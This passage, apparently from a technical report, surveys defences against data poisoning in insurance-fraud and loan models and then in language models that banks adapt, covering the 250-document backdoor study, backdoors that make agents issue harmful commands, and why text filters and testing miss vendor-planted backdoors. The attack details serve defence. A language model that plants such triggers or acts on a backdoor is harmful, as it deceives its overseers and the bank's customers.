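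Late labels make a check for flipped labels more likely to flag correct ones. An investigation can take months, and the insurer may label the claim honest until it ends. The first confirmed case of a new fraud scheme can then look mislabeled, because similar cases that nobody has investigated yet are still labeled honest. The insurer could repeat the check after the investigations finish, but until then the model would have to train without the disputed cases.

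Ali and colleagues note that wrong labels often occur in sparsely populated regions of the data or near the boundary between classes, where they are hard to tell from genuinely difficult cases. Two methods for finding unusual records were of little use in their tests, like the outlier filters in Milan.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, looks for labels that a model strongly disputes. For insurance claims, it works like this:

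1. Staff divide the claims into, say, five parts, train a model on four of them and use it to score the fifth. They rotate the parts until every claim has a score from a model that never saw its label.
2. They average the fraud probabilities of all claims labelled "fraud", and the honest probabilities of all claims labelled "honest". These two averages serve as thresholds.
3. If a claim labelled "honest" has a fraud probability above the fraud threshold, they count it as a probable error. They apply the same rule in the other direction.
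4. The counts give an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong. Staff then remove or review the most doubtful ones.

The separate thresholds help with rare classes because a hidden fraud only needs to score above the average for claims labelled "fraud", even if that average is low. The method can find some of the 15 hidden frauds, provided they resemble frauds that kept their labels. If an attacker has flipped every case of one scheme, the models in step 1 have no correctly labelled examples of it to learn from, so the method is unlikely to flag the false labels.

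Correct labels on new types of fraud are at risk here too. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes a variant that flags for removal the records in each class whose labels the model gives the lowest probability. If the data include five cases of a new scheme, one in each part, each model trains on 8,000 claims that contain only four of them. It will probably give the fifth a low fraud score, which puts that case's correct fraud label near the top of the list for removal.

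Such checks also flag many correct labels. *Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data* (Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher, 2025) tested 20 methods on data in tables. When 20–30% of the labels were wrong, the best methods found about 80% of the errors, but only 58–65% of the labels they flagged were wrong. A check that found 80% of the 500 flipped labels in the insurance example, with 60% of its flags correct, would catch 400 of them and also flag about 267 correct labels. If half of those 267 were fraud labels, deleting everything flagged would remove nearly half of the 285 genuine fraud labels that remain.

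It might do worse in practice, since Ali and colleagues found that results varied more when few labels were wrong. Natural errors can also be harder to find than artificial ones. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), human reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of 40,000 document pages. Confident learning estimated 2% to 6%, and found less than a quarter of the bad labels with its default settings.

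Choosing another method doesn't reliably solve the problem. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that no method was best in every case, though one that averages a model's predictions throughout training was consistently near the top. These benchmarks use natural or simulated errors, but an attacker who knows the check can choose the flips it is least likely to flag.

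It is probably safest to use both automatic checks to choose which claims a person reviews first. An insurer could require a second investigator to agree before anyone removes a fraud label, and could keep confirmed cases of new schemes in the training data whatever their scores.

### Blind second review

A blind review checks labels without relying on a model. Staff draw claims at random, hide the existing labels and have investigators who did not handle those claims label them again. Staff then compare the new labels with the old ones, and a third person settles any disagreements. Because the draw is random, an attacker can't know which claims will be reviewed.

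A sample of 500 from the 10,000 claims would contain about 24 of the false frauds, enough to alert the insurer. It would contain on average less than one of the 15 hidden frauds, with a 46% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the insurer would have to review about 1,700 of the claims labelled "honest". It can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where a false label would be worth most, for example among large claims or those from one broker.

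Reviewers make mistakes too. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% among radiologists, who disagree in nearly 25% of cases in some tasks. If claims investigators were similar, their errors could cause almost as many disagreements as a 5% attack. Evidence that arrives late causes further disagreements. A reviewer who opens a file in October may see a police report that didn't exist when a colleague approved the claim in March. Both labels were reasonable at the time, so the reviewer needs to know what evidence was available when each label was assigned.

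### Logs of label changes

A log of label changes can expose an attack that leaves no statistical trace. For each change, it should record the old and new labels, the person or program responsible, the time and the reason. The people who edit labels should not be able to edit the log. Staff can then look for an employee who changes unusually many labels from fraud to legitimate, or for changes with no new document in the file.

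When a class is rare, an attacker may need to change only a few labels, and 15 changes spread over a year and several user accounts may not stand out in the log. Late labels also fill the log with legitimate corrections, because insurers routinely change "honest" to "fraud" as investigations finish. Changes from "fraud" to "honest" should be less common, so an insurer could have a second person approve each one.

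The log of label changes won't reveal a label that was false from the start, as when a dishonest claims handler first records a fraud as honest. A guide from the publisher O'Reilly suggests running the model on the firm's own employees, consultants and contractors and looking for suspiciously favourable results. This may reveal an insider who has trained the model to pass their own claims, but probably not one who has trained it to pass a friend's.

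## Filtering false records out of loan data

A lender's model for setting interest rates is trained on numerical labels, so a false record can be off by a lot or a little, whereas an insurance fraud label is either right or wrong. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents TRIM, a purification filter for models trained on numerical labels. Researchers still compare new filters with it.

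### How TRIM chooses which records to keep

Suppose a lender has *N* records and expects *n* of them to be genuine. TRIM looks for the *n* records that a single model can fit best and drops the rest. In symbols, it chooses a set *I* of *n* records and the model's parameters θ so as to minimise

(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*, θ) − *y*)², summed over the records in *I*.

Here *y* is the interest rate on a past loan, and *f*(*x*, θ) is the rate the model predicts from the loan's details *x*. Some kinds of linear regression add a penalty for large weights.

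A computer can't try every possible set, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 80 records out of 100. TRIM takes a shortcut:

1. It picks *n* records at random and fits the model to them.
2. It measures the model's error on all *N* records and selects the *n* with the smallest errors.
3. It fits the model again, to those *n* records only.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

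The simplest model predicts the average rate for every borrower. Suppose four genuine loans to similar borrowers have rates of 5%, 6%, 6% and 7%, which average 6%. Someone adds two false records at 20%, raising the average to 10.67%. The lender sets TRIM to keep four records. If its random starting selection is 5%, 6%, 20% and 20%, the average is 12.75%. The four records closest to that are 7%, 6%, 6% and one of the 20% records, which average 9.75%. The four closest to 9.75% are the genuine records, so the next average is 6% and the selection stops changing.

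The error never rises from one round to the next and the number of possible sets is finite, so the procedure always ends. Jagielski and colleagues needed a few dozen rounds at most. But it can end with the wrong set of records. If the random start is 6, 7, 20 and 20, the average is 13.25, and the four closest records have those same rates, so TRIM stops with a worse answer than the unfiltered average. In this example, the lender could avoid the problem by starting from several random sets and keeping the result with the lowest error.

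Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the damage, but it applies only to the best possible set, which TRIM may not find. Let *n* be the number of genuine records and α the number of false records divided by *n*. The best set fits at least as well as the set of all genuine records, which was one of the options. At most α*n* of its records can be false, so at least (1 − α)*n* are genuine. Even if these genuine records account for all the error in the set, their mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error of a model trained on clean data. For α = 0.2, this factor is 1.25. A poisoning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of 0.25, which gives a factor of 1.33.

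The limit holds whatever the false records look like, but it covers only the average error on genuine records that the filter kept. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, object that such a guarantee gives no assurance about any single prediction, and a loan applicant cares about the prediction for their own application.

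### Results on loans, medicine doses and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each of three public data sets, trained on a third of them and averaged the results of five runs. False records made up between 4% and 20% of the training set. The loan data came from Lending Club, and the model predicted each loan's interest rate. Some of its inputs, such as the amount of principal already repaid, exist only after a lender has set the rate, so the task only roughly resembles pricing a new loan.

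The loan model was fairly hard to poison. With a poisoning rate of 20% and no defence, the mean squared error of LASSO, a common linear model, was between 0.027 and 0.038, depending on how the researchers generated the false records. They had rescaled interest rates to between 0 and 1, so the typical error was about 16% to 19% of the full range. On house prices, the same model's error ranged from 0.052 to 0.369. The researchers suggest that poisoning did less damage on the loan data because a linear model fits that data poorly to begin with. The genuine records are already widely scattered, so false records differ less from them and shift the model less.

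TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's on all three data sets, including the loans, for both LASSO and ridge regression, another common linear model. For one house-price model, the error was 6.42% lower than without poisoning. The paper also reports, though not specifically for loans, an error 1,295 times lower than that of Huber regression, an older method that limits the influence of outliers by counting large errors in proportion to their size instead of squaring them. The most worrying damage was in the medical data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Without a defence, a 20% poisoning rate changed the LASSO model's recommended dose by at least 139% for half the patients.

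These results also depend on information that a lender would not have, since the researchers told TRIM exactly how many false records to expect.

### Estimating the poisoning rate

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested how TRIM performs when it is given the wrong poisoning rate. They poisoned the same three data sets at a rate of 4% and gave TRIM estimates from 0% to 10%. With low estimates, TRIM left false records in the data. With high estimates, it also removed genuine records, and the models became less accurate again.

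iTrim, a version of TRIM, estimates the share of false records from the data. It runs TRIM several times, each time assuming a higher share, and measures how well the model fits the remaining records. While false records are still present, each increase in the assumed share improves the fit sharply. Once they are gone, removing more records improves it only a little. iTrim stops at the first step where the improvement falls below a small threshold. That step is one past the point where the fit levels off, so iTrim tends to remove slightly too many records rather than too few.

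Müller and colleagues reject the alternative of trying several rates and seeing which model does best on held-back records, because those records come from the same poisoned source. A lender with a trusted set of records does not have this problem.

iTrim was tested on 26 data sets, including the loan data, with poisoning rates from 0% to 10%. It consistently did better than TRIM set to an assumed poisoning rate of 14%, a deliberately cautious guess. In the warfarin data, a 2% rate of false records raised the median model's average error from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. A run took about 1.6 minutes on average, which is trivial for a lender that retrains monthly.

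In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest assuming that 20% of records are false when the actual rate is unknown. Their filter, Proda, fits models to many small random groups of records, so that at least one group is likely to contain no false records. If 20% of records are false, a random group of five is clean about a third of the time, and with 29 groups, the chance that none is clean is only 1 in 100,000. Proda then uses each model to select the records that fit it best, refits the model to them, and keeps the model with the lowest error. The paper's tests included loan data, but five loans are far too few to fit a model with 88 inputs reliably, so even a clean group may be a poor starting point.

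The false records used to test iTrim were also easy to handle. Müller and colleagues made them by moving the number to be predicted to the opposite end of its range. In lending, that would mean very low interest rates for loans that should have had very high ones, or the reverse. Huber regression without a filter handled such records almost as well as iTrim. Its average error on the warfarin data rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

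### False records close to the genuine ones

If the two false loans in the small example have a rate of 7% instead of 20%, the six rates are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and the unfiltered average is 6.33. The four records that fit together best are 6, 7, 7 and 7, with an average of 6.75. The filter has removed two genuine loans and kept both false ones, and the filtered average is more than twice as far from the true average of 6 as the unfiltered one.

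The table shows what happens as the filter removes more records. "Error" is the mean squared error on the records it keeps.

| Records removed | Error, false loans at 20% | Average rate, false loans at 20% | Error, false loans at 7% | Average rate, false loans at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 10.67 | 0.56 | 6.33 |
| 1 | 31.8 | 8.80 | 0.24 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.00 | 0.19 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5.67 or 6.33 | 0.0 | 7.00 |

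When the false loans are at 20%, the error drops sharply once the filter removes the second record, and iTrim can detect this drop. When they are at 7%, the error shrinks at every step without a sharp drop, while the average moves further from the truth. This happens because the false records are closer to each other than the genuine ones are. TRIM's guarantee still holds, but it covers only two of the four genuine loans, the 6 and the 7 that the filter kept, and the model fits those two well.

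*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, published in January 2026, tests this weakness on real data. In its loan experiments, the researchers used 3,361 Lending Club loans for training, varied the poisoning rate from 0% to 45%, and repeated each test ten times with different random splits. They generated false records using an adjustable setting that ranged from doing the most damage to being the hardest to detect. The simulated attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence the lender used.

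The defences tested were TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER. SEVER measures how strongly, and in which direction, each record pulls on the model's parameters, and removes the records with the most extreme pull. All three protected poorly against inconspicuous false records. When the attack favoured low visibility over damage, most of the defences gave a larger error than using no defence. Even against false records designed purely for damage, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. Results were worse overall for small neural networks trained on the loans than for linear models.

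One setting probably made the filters look worse than they need to be. Some filters require an assumed poisoning rate, and because the tested rates went up to 45%, the researchers set these filters to reject 40% of the records in every test. At the lowest poisoning rate above zero, 7.5%, such a filter discards at least a third of the genuine loans. The least visible false records also did the least damage, so losing that much good data could easily do more harm than the poisoning. A lender with a more accurate estimate of the rate might get better results, but the false records would still resemble the genuine ones, as the frauds in the Milan simulation did.

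The same weakness had already appeared in models that sort records into classes. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that remove unusual records before training, such as those far from the average of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or badly fitted by a first model. Despite the filters, poisoning about 3% of the training data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, designed without any defence in mind, failed against the same filters.

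Koh and colleagues found that false records can make each other harder to detect. A single record far from all the genuine ones looks isolated, but a small cluster of such records does not, because each has close neighbours. False records can also fit the model well, because the model is trained on them. However, the study's simulated attacker had a great deal of information, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The filters were also fully automatic, and a person reading the records might have noticed something odd.

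The outlier filter in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the damage from conspicuous false records but could not deal effectively with flipped labels. Flipped labels do less damage than conspicuous false records when the data is unfiltered, but more when the filter is used.

For a lender, the practical danger is that a filter makes the model worse without anyone noticing. The lender can't detect this from the filter's own statistics, as the shrinking errors in the table show. But it can train one model with the filter and one without, test both on a trusted set, and at least avoid choosing the worse one.

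### BayesClean and the width of the band

The paper that reports the 2026 tests also proposes its own filter, BayesClean. Whereas TRIM removes a fixed number of records, BayesClean removes every record that is further from its predicted value than a threshold set from the data.

It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each loan both a predicted rate and a predictive variance, a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The variance for a loan with details *x* is

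σ² = 1/β + *x*ᵀΣ*x*.

The first term is the ordinary scatter of rates around the model's predictions, which the method estimates from the data. The second is the uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is larger for unusual loans. Poisoning tends to increase the first term because a single model can't fit the genuine and false records equally well. This widens the band of acceptable values, so the filter rejects fewer records when the model's predictions are least reliable.

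BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the tests, the researchers rejected the flagged records too. They used the same limits for every data set and poisoning rate.

When a simplified version is applied to the six loans with the false records at 7%, the prediction is 6.33 and the predictive standard deviation is about 0.88. The inner band runs from 5.9 to 6.8 and contains only the two genuine loans at 6%, so the estimate returns to 6. This is partly luck, since with the false records at 20%, the band runs from 6.7 to 14.6 and contains only one record, the genuine loan at 7%.

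*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* presents the gains on the real data as curves and gives no single figure for loans. BayesClean did better than most other filters once the poisoning rate passed roughly 20% to 30%, including when the false records were inconspicuous, but was only competitive at lower rates. Its results were also steadier than those of TRIM, SEVER and Proda, which usually did well at low rates and then deteriorated. In a separate test on artificial data, TRIM began to miss false records at a rate of about 24%, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of false records.

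Few lenders are likely to face poisoning rates that high, and the thief in the Milan simulation needed only a tiny fraction of that rate. A small lender could conceivably face a rate of 20% if one broker supplied a fifth of its loans, and BayesClean would be most useful in a case like that.

If the errors follow a bell curve, only about 38% of genuine records fall within the filter's narrow band of half a standard deviation around their predictions, so the filter as tested would discard most of a clean training set. A lender could have staff inspect the flagged records instead of deleting them, but there would be many to inspect. The filter also protected neural networks less well, and some defended networks did worse than undefended ones.

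The formula in the paper needs correcting before anyone uses it. It accepts a record if |*y*| is at most |μ + 0.5σ|, where μ is the prediction, but this condition does not define a band around μ. The researchers rescaled their data so that many values are negative. For a prediction of −2 with σ = 1, the printed rule would reject a record at exactly −2, because its absolute value, 2, exceeds the limit of 1.5.

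A competing method, DUTI, finds the training records that contribute most to errors on a trusted set of loans known to be genuine. It performed well with 101 trusted loans but badly on one set of house prices. A lender that can check about a hundred loans by hand therefore has a reasonable alternative to BayesClean.

### Partition voting

Another approach makes no attempt to find the false records. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how much influence any one record can have:

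1. A hash function assigns each record to one of, say, 250 slices.
2. The lender trains a separate model on each slice.
3. For each new application, all 250 models vote, and the majority decides.

A record's slice depends only on its own contents. An attacker who adds a record therefore changes only one slice and the model trained on it. Training must also be repeatable, so the lender sorts the records in each slice and fixes the random starting values.

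Suppose the models vote 180 to 70 to reject a loan. In the worst case, one false record can reverse the vote of the model trained on its slice. After 54 such changes the vote is 126 to 124, and the lender still rejects the loan. The 55th could produce a tie, which would leave the outcome to the tie-breaking rule. So nobody can change this decision by inserting or removing 54 or fewer records. In general, the guaranteed number is half the gap between the two vote counts, rounded down. If the winning side would lose a tie, the gap is first reduced by one.

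Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the altered record may move to a different slice. The guarantee in the example therefore covers 27 altered records. For attacks that only flip labels, Levine and Feizi describe a variant that ignores the label when it assigns slices, so each flip affects only one model.

The lender doesn't need to know whether its data are clean. If they contain 54 false records or fewer, removing those records would not change the decision. But the decision can still be wrong, because 250 models trained on honest data can misjudge an applicant.

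The protection is also weakest for borderline applications, which an attacker would most want to target because their outcomes are the easiest to change. If the vote is 130 to 120, the guarantee covers only four changes. And 54 is not a large number for a determined criminal, since the thieves in the Milan simulation added at least that many false records.

However, the guarantee assumes that a single record can completely change a model. One extra loan among two hundred usually shifts a model's predictions only slightly. Hammoudeh and Lowd think the assumption is often too pessimistic, so they calculate how many changes each model can withstand and obtain stronger guarantees in many cases.

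### What the votes cost

Each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on pictures, not financial records. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The training times apply if one graphics processor trains the models one after another.

| Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test pictures withstand | Total training time |
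|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 300 minutes |

More models did not bring more protection here. In principle, an attacker has to change more votes when there are 250 models, but models trained on 200 pictures each are so inaccurate that they often disagree, which leaves small gaps between the vote counts. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, 1,200 models still reached 95.9% accuracy, and the predictions for at least half of the test pictures withstood 448 changes to the training data. The accuracy lost by splitting the data therefore depends heavily on how much data each model needs.

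For lenders, the shortage of defaults may matter more than the total number of records. If a lender has 50,000 past loans and 3% of the borrowers defaulted, each of 250 slices contains about 200 loans and only six defaults. Fraud is even rarer. At Stripe's rate of one fraud in 1,000 payments, a million payments split among 250 models would give each about four frauds. With 25 models, each would have about 40, but even a unanimous vote would then be guaranteed to withstand no more than 12 changes to the training data.

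The computing demands are easier to meet, because each model trains on a small slice of the data and many machines can train the models at the same time. Every application has to go through all 250 models. The delay hardly matters for a loan decision but could be a problem for a card payment that the bank must approve within milliseconds. Staff also have to explain a rejection that 250 different models produced.

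A lender that predicts a rate instead of a yes or no can use the median in place of the vote. In the six-loan example, the median is 6.5% whether the false records are at 7% or 20%, while the average moves from 6.33% to 10.67%. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this stability to guarantee limits on predictions. If 200 of 251 models predict a rate of at most 8%, the median stays at or below 8% as long as at least 126 models do, so inserting or removing 74 records can't push it higher. In their experiments, they could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of predictions when the attacker changed 1% of the training set, and up to 30% at 4%. The simulated attacker could delete records but not insert any.

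One dishonest supplier is often a greater threat to a lender than scattered false records. A broker who supplies 5,000 of the 50,000 loans could have loans in all 250 slices, which would leave no guarantee. However, Levine and Feizi's proof allows any fixed rule for assigning slices, so a lender could assign them by broker. All of one broker's loans would then go to the same model, so the broker could change only one vote, however many false loans it supplied. The slices would be uneven, and each model would learn from the customers of only a few brokers. The lender would also have to know who its brokers really are, because one that trades under ten names could control ten votes.

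## Poisoned documents in language models that banks adapt

A lender can inspect its own loan records, but a bank that uses a language model also depends on text it has never seen. Few banks train such a model from scratch. Usually a vendor pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. The bank then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller collection, such as company filings, news articles, internal policies and customer messages. The finished model might sort complaints or judge whether a news story is good or bad for a company's shares.

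Poisoned documents can enter at either stage, since an attacker may be able to reach the vendor's data by posting on the web or the bank's data by writing to the bank. The bank can check only the data it collects itself, and it may not have the model's weights if it fine-tunes the model on the vendor's servers. A backdoor in the vendor's model could also reach every bank that adapts it, much as one bad contributor could affect every bank that relies on Falcon.

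### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an unrealistic number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The widely quoted figure of 250 documents comes from this study, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

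The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

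The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Souly and colleagues considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

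The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that banks control. They fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples given to the Llama model rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A bank therefore can't count on diluting poisoned examples with more clean ones. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned examples led a model to treat chosen words as negative. In a model that rates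 financial news, such a word could be a company's name.

The study leaves several questions open, as it tested only simple planted behaviours in models with at most 13 billion parameters. The researchers also did not put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In its summary of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety rules, harder to plant than gibberish. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, and that writing 250 is trivial by comparison.

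### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more complex backdoor can survive post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another.

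The researchers then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, using the less effective trigger. In a single run, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. An amount of poisoned text that reliably makes a model produce gibberish may therefore teach it a more complex behaviour only weakly, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

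Other planted behaviours fade after fine-tuning on clean data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to prefer one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one.

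Fine-tuning removed more of this preference from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so clean fine-tuning tends to correct it. Clean data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning on it may do little to remove the backdoor. If so, a hidden trigger would be a longer-lasting problem for a bank than a general bias towards one company.

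The rule that the number of documents matters more than their share does not hold for every kind of poisoning either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage to a model's quality. They found that

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. As the share falls towards zero, so does the damage. More clean text therefore does protect against someone who only wants to make the model worse. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the share also mattered for one kind of fine-tuning poison: 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000.

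### What text filters can see

Vendors and banks can both filter text before training. The loan filters screened for numbers that fit a model badly, but a text filter can use more information, including the text's source, its wording and the truth of its claims.

A source allow-list admits text only from approved places, such as a regulator's database of filings or a licensed news service. It doesn't check who wrote the text, so poisoned text could still enter through filings, which companies write themselves, or through readers' comments on news pages. Graf and colleagues tested how much text planted in comments would get through, using saved copies of web pages to avoid posting on live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. When they replaced these with planted text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed a set of filters for language and quality.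 Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that planted text would get through on about 0.13% of pages.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. That is laborious but possible with automated posting. The filters barely distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones, 7.2% of which passed. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately. A bank that collects news pages could easily do the same.

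Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it can catch someone who submits the same text many times. It made no difference in the comment test, probably because it compared whole pages, and pages that share a comment can differ everywhere else. A bank could compare paragraphs instead, but it would have to make exceptions for the standard legal warnings that appear in thousands of filings.

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It should easily spot long stretches of gibberish, but a short odd phrase may barely change the average over a whole document. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 have a probability of 1 in 20 and ten have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its perplexity is 21.3, compared with 20 for a document without the odd phrase. Scoring each passage separately would expose the phrase, but it would probably also flag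 account numbers, share codes and tables. Fluent false claims would still pass the filter. Similarly, when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite documents before training, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

Counting words can reveal a trigger that appears unusually often. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) proposes this check for fine-tuning data. Draganov and colleagues compared word counts with those in a reference collection and caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor data set, with no false positives. The same method wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples in a clean data set, and neither data set was financial.

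They also asked another language model to look for suspicious themes and remove matching examples. This caught all the conventional poison too, but with a false positive rate of 6%, and it flagged 7.8% of the clean data. At the 7.8% rate, a bank with 50,000 clean customer messages would have 3,900 flagged for staff to read or throw away. Unusual messages, such as angry complaints, might be flagged more often than others, and a model for handling complaints needs those examples.

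Reviewing models have also done well on financial news. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a news paragraph was true without consulting other sources. The models were 95.4% accurate on one test set and 96.3% on another. The task comes from *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), which describes a benchmark of real news paragraphs and slightly altered false versions.

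As with card fraud, there are many false positives when the target is rare. If a bank collects 100,000 paragraphs, 250 of them false, and the reviewing model misjudges 4% of the true paragraphs and 4% of the false ones, only about one flag in 18 is correct. The false paragraphs in the benchmark were also not designed to poison a model, and an attacker could test drafts on a similar reviewer first.

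A bank can check claims against a reference database instead of relying on a model's judgement. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that splits a text into claims, looks for evidence and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For calculated figures, it picks a formula from a library of 47, takes the inputs from tables and repeats the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. For example, if a document gives a profit margin of 12% but the accounts show a profit of €5 million on revenue of €50 million, which is a margin of 10%, the system should mark the claim as contradicted.

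The system had an F1 score of 90.2% on calculated figures. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *FinGround* checks a model's answers, so using its method on training documents would be a new application. Cost would matter with a large collection, and *FISCAL* (2025) describes a small model trained to check financial claims cheaply. *FinVet* (2025) combines a document search with outside fact-checking, which could help when the bank's own database has no entry.

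In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned models by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, then checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was wrong.

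Checking documents against a financial database might work less well than checking them against a medical one, because earnings, credit ratings and company ownership change much faster than medical knowledge. An outdated entry would make correct news look false. The check would also pass a document that plants a backdoor without making any factual claim.

Draganov and colleagues also found poison that survived eleven data-level defences, and they advise adding provenance records and audits of the trained model.

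### When the vendor plants the backdoor

All these filters assume that whoever trains the model is honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that turns a rejection into an approval after a tiny change to the application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this change to applicants.

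Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can add such a backdoor to any model if the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Their construction uses digital signatures, so only someone with a secret key can work out the necessary change. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one application on which the original and backdoored models disagree, so more testing of this kind would not help the bank.

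They also proved that even if a bank has the model's weights and training data, no efficient program could tell a dishonestly trained model from an honestly trained one. But this proof covers only certain simple networks, including one type with a single hidden layer, not large language models.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer program to solve, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. They also assume that the attacker carries out the training. Someone who can only post documents on the web has much less power.

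Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who plants a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples relies on training to teach the model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

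However, the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and a bank would probably have them only after something had gone wrong, so the result is more useful for investigating an incident than for checking a newly delivered model. The bank also needs access to the model's weights.

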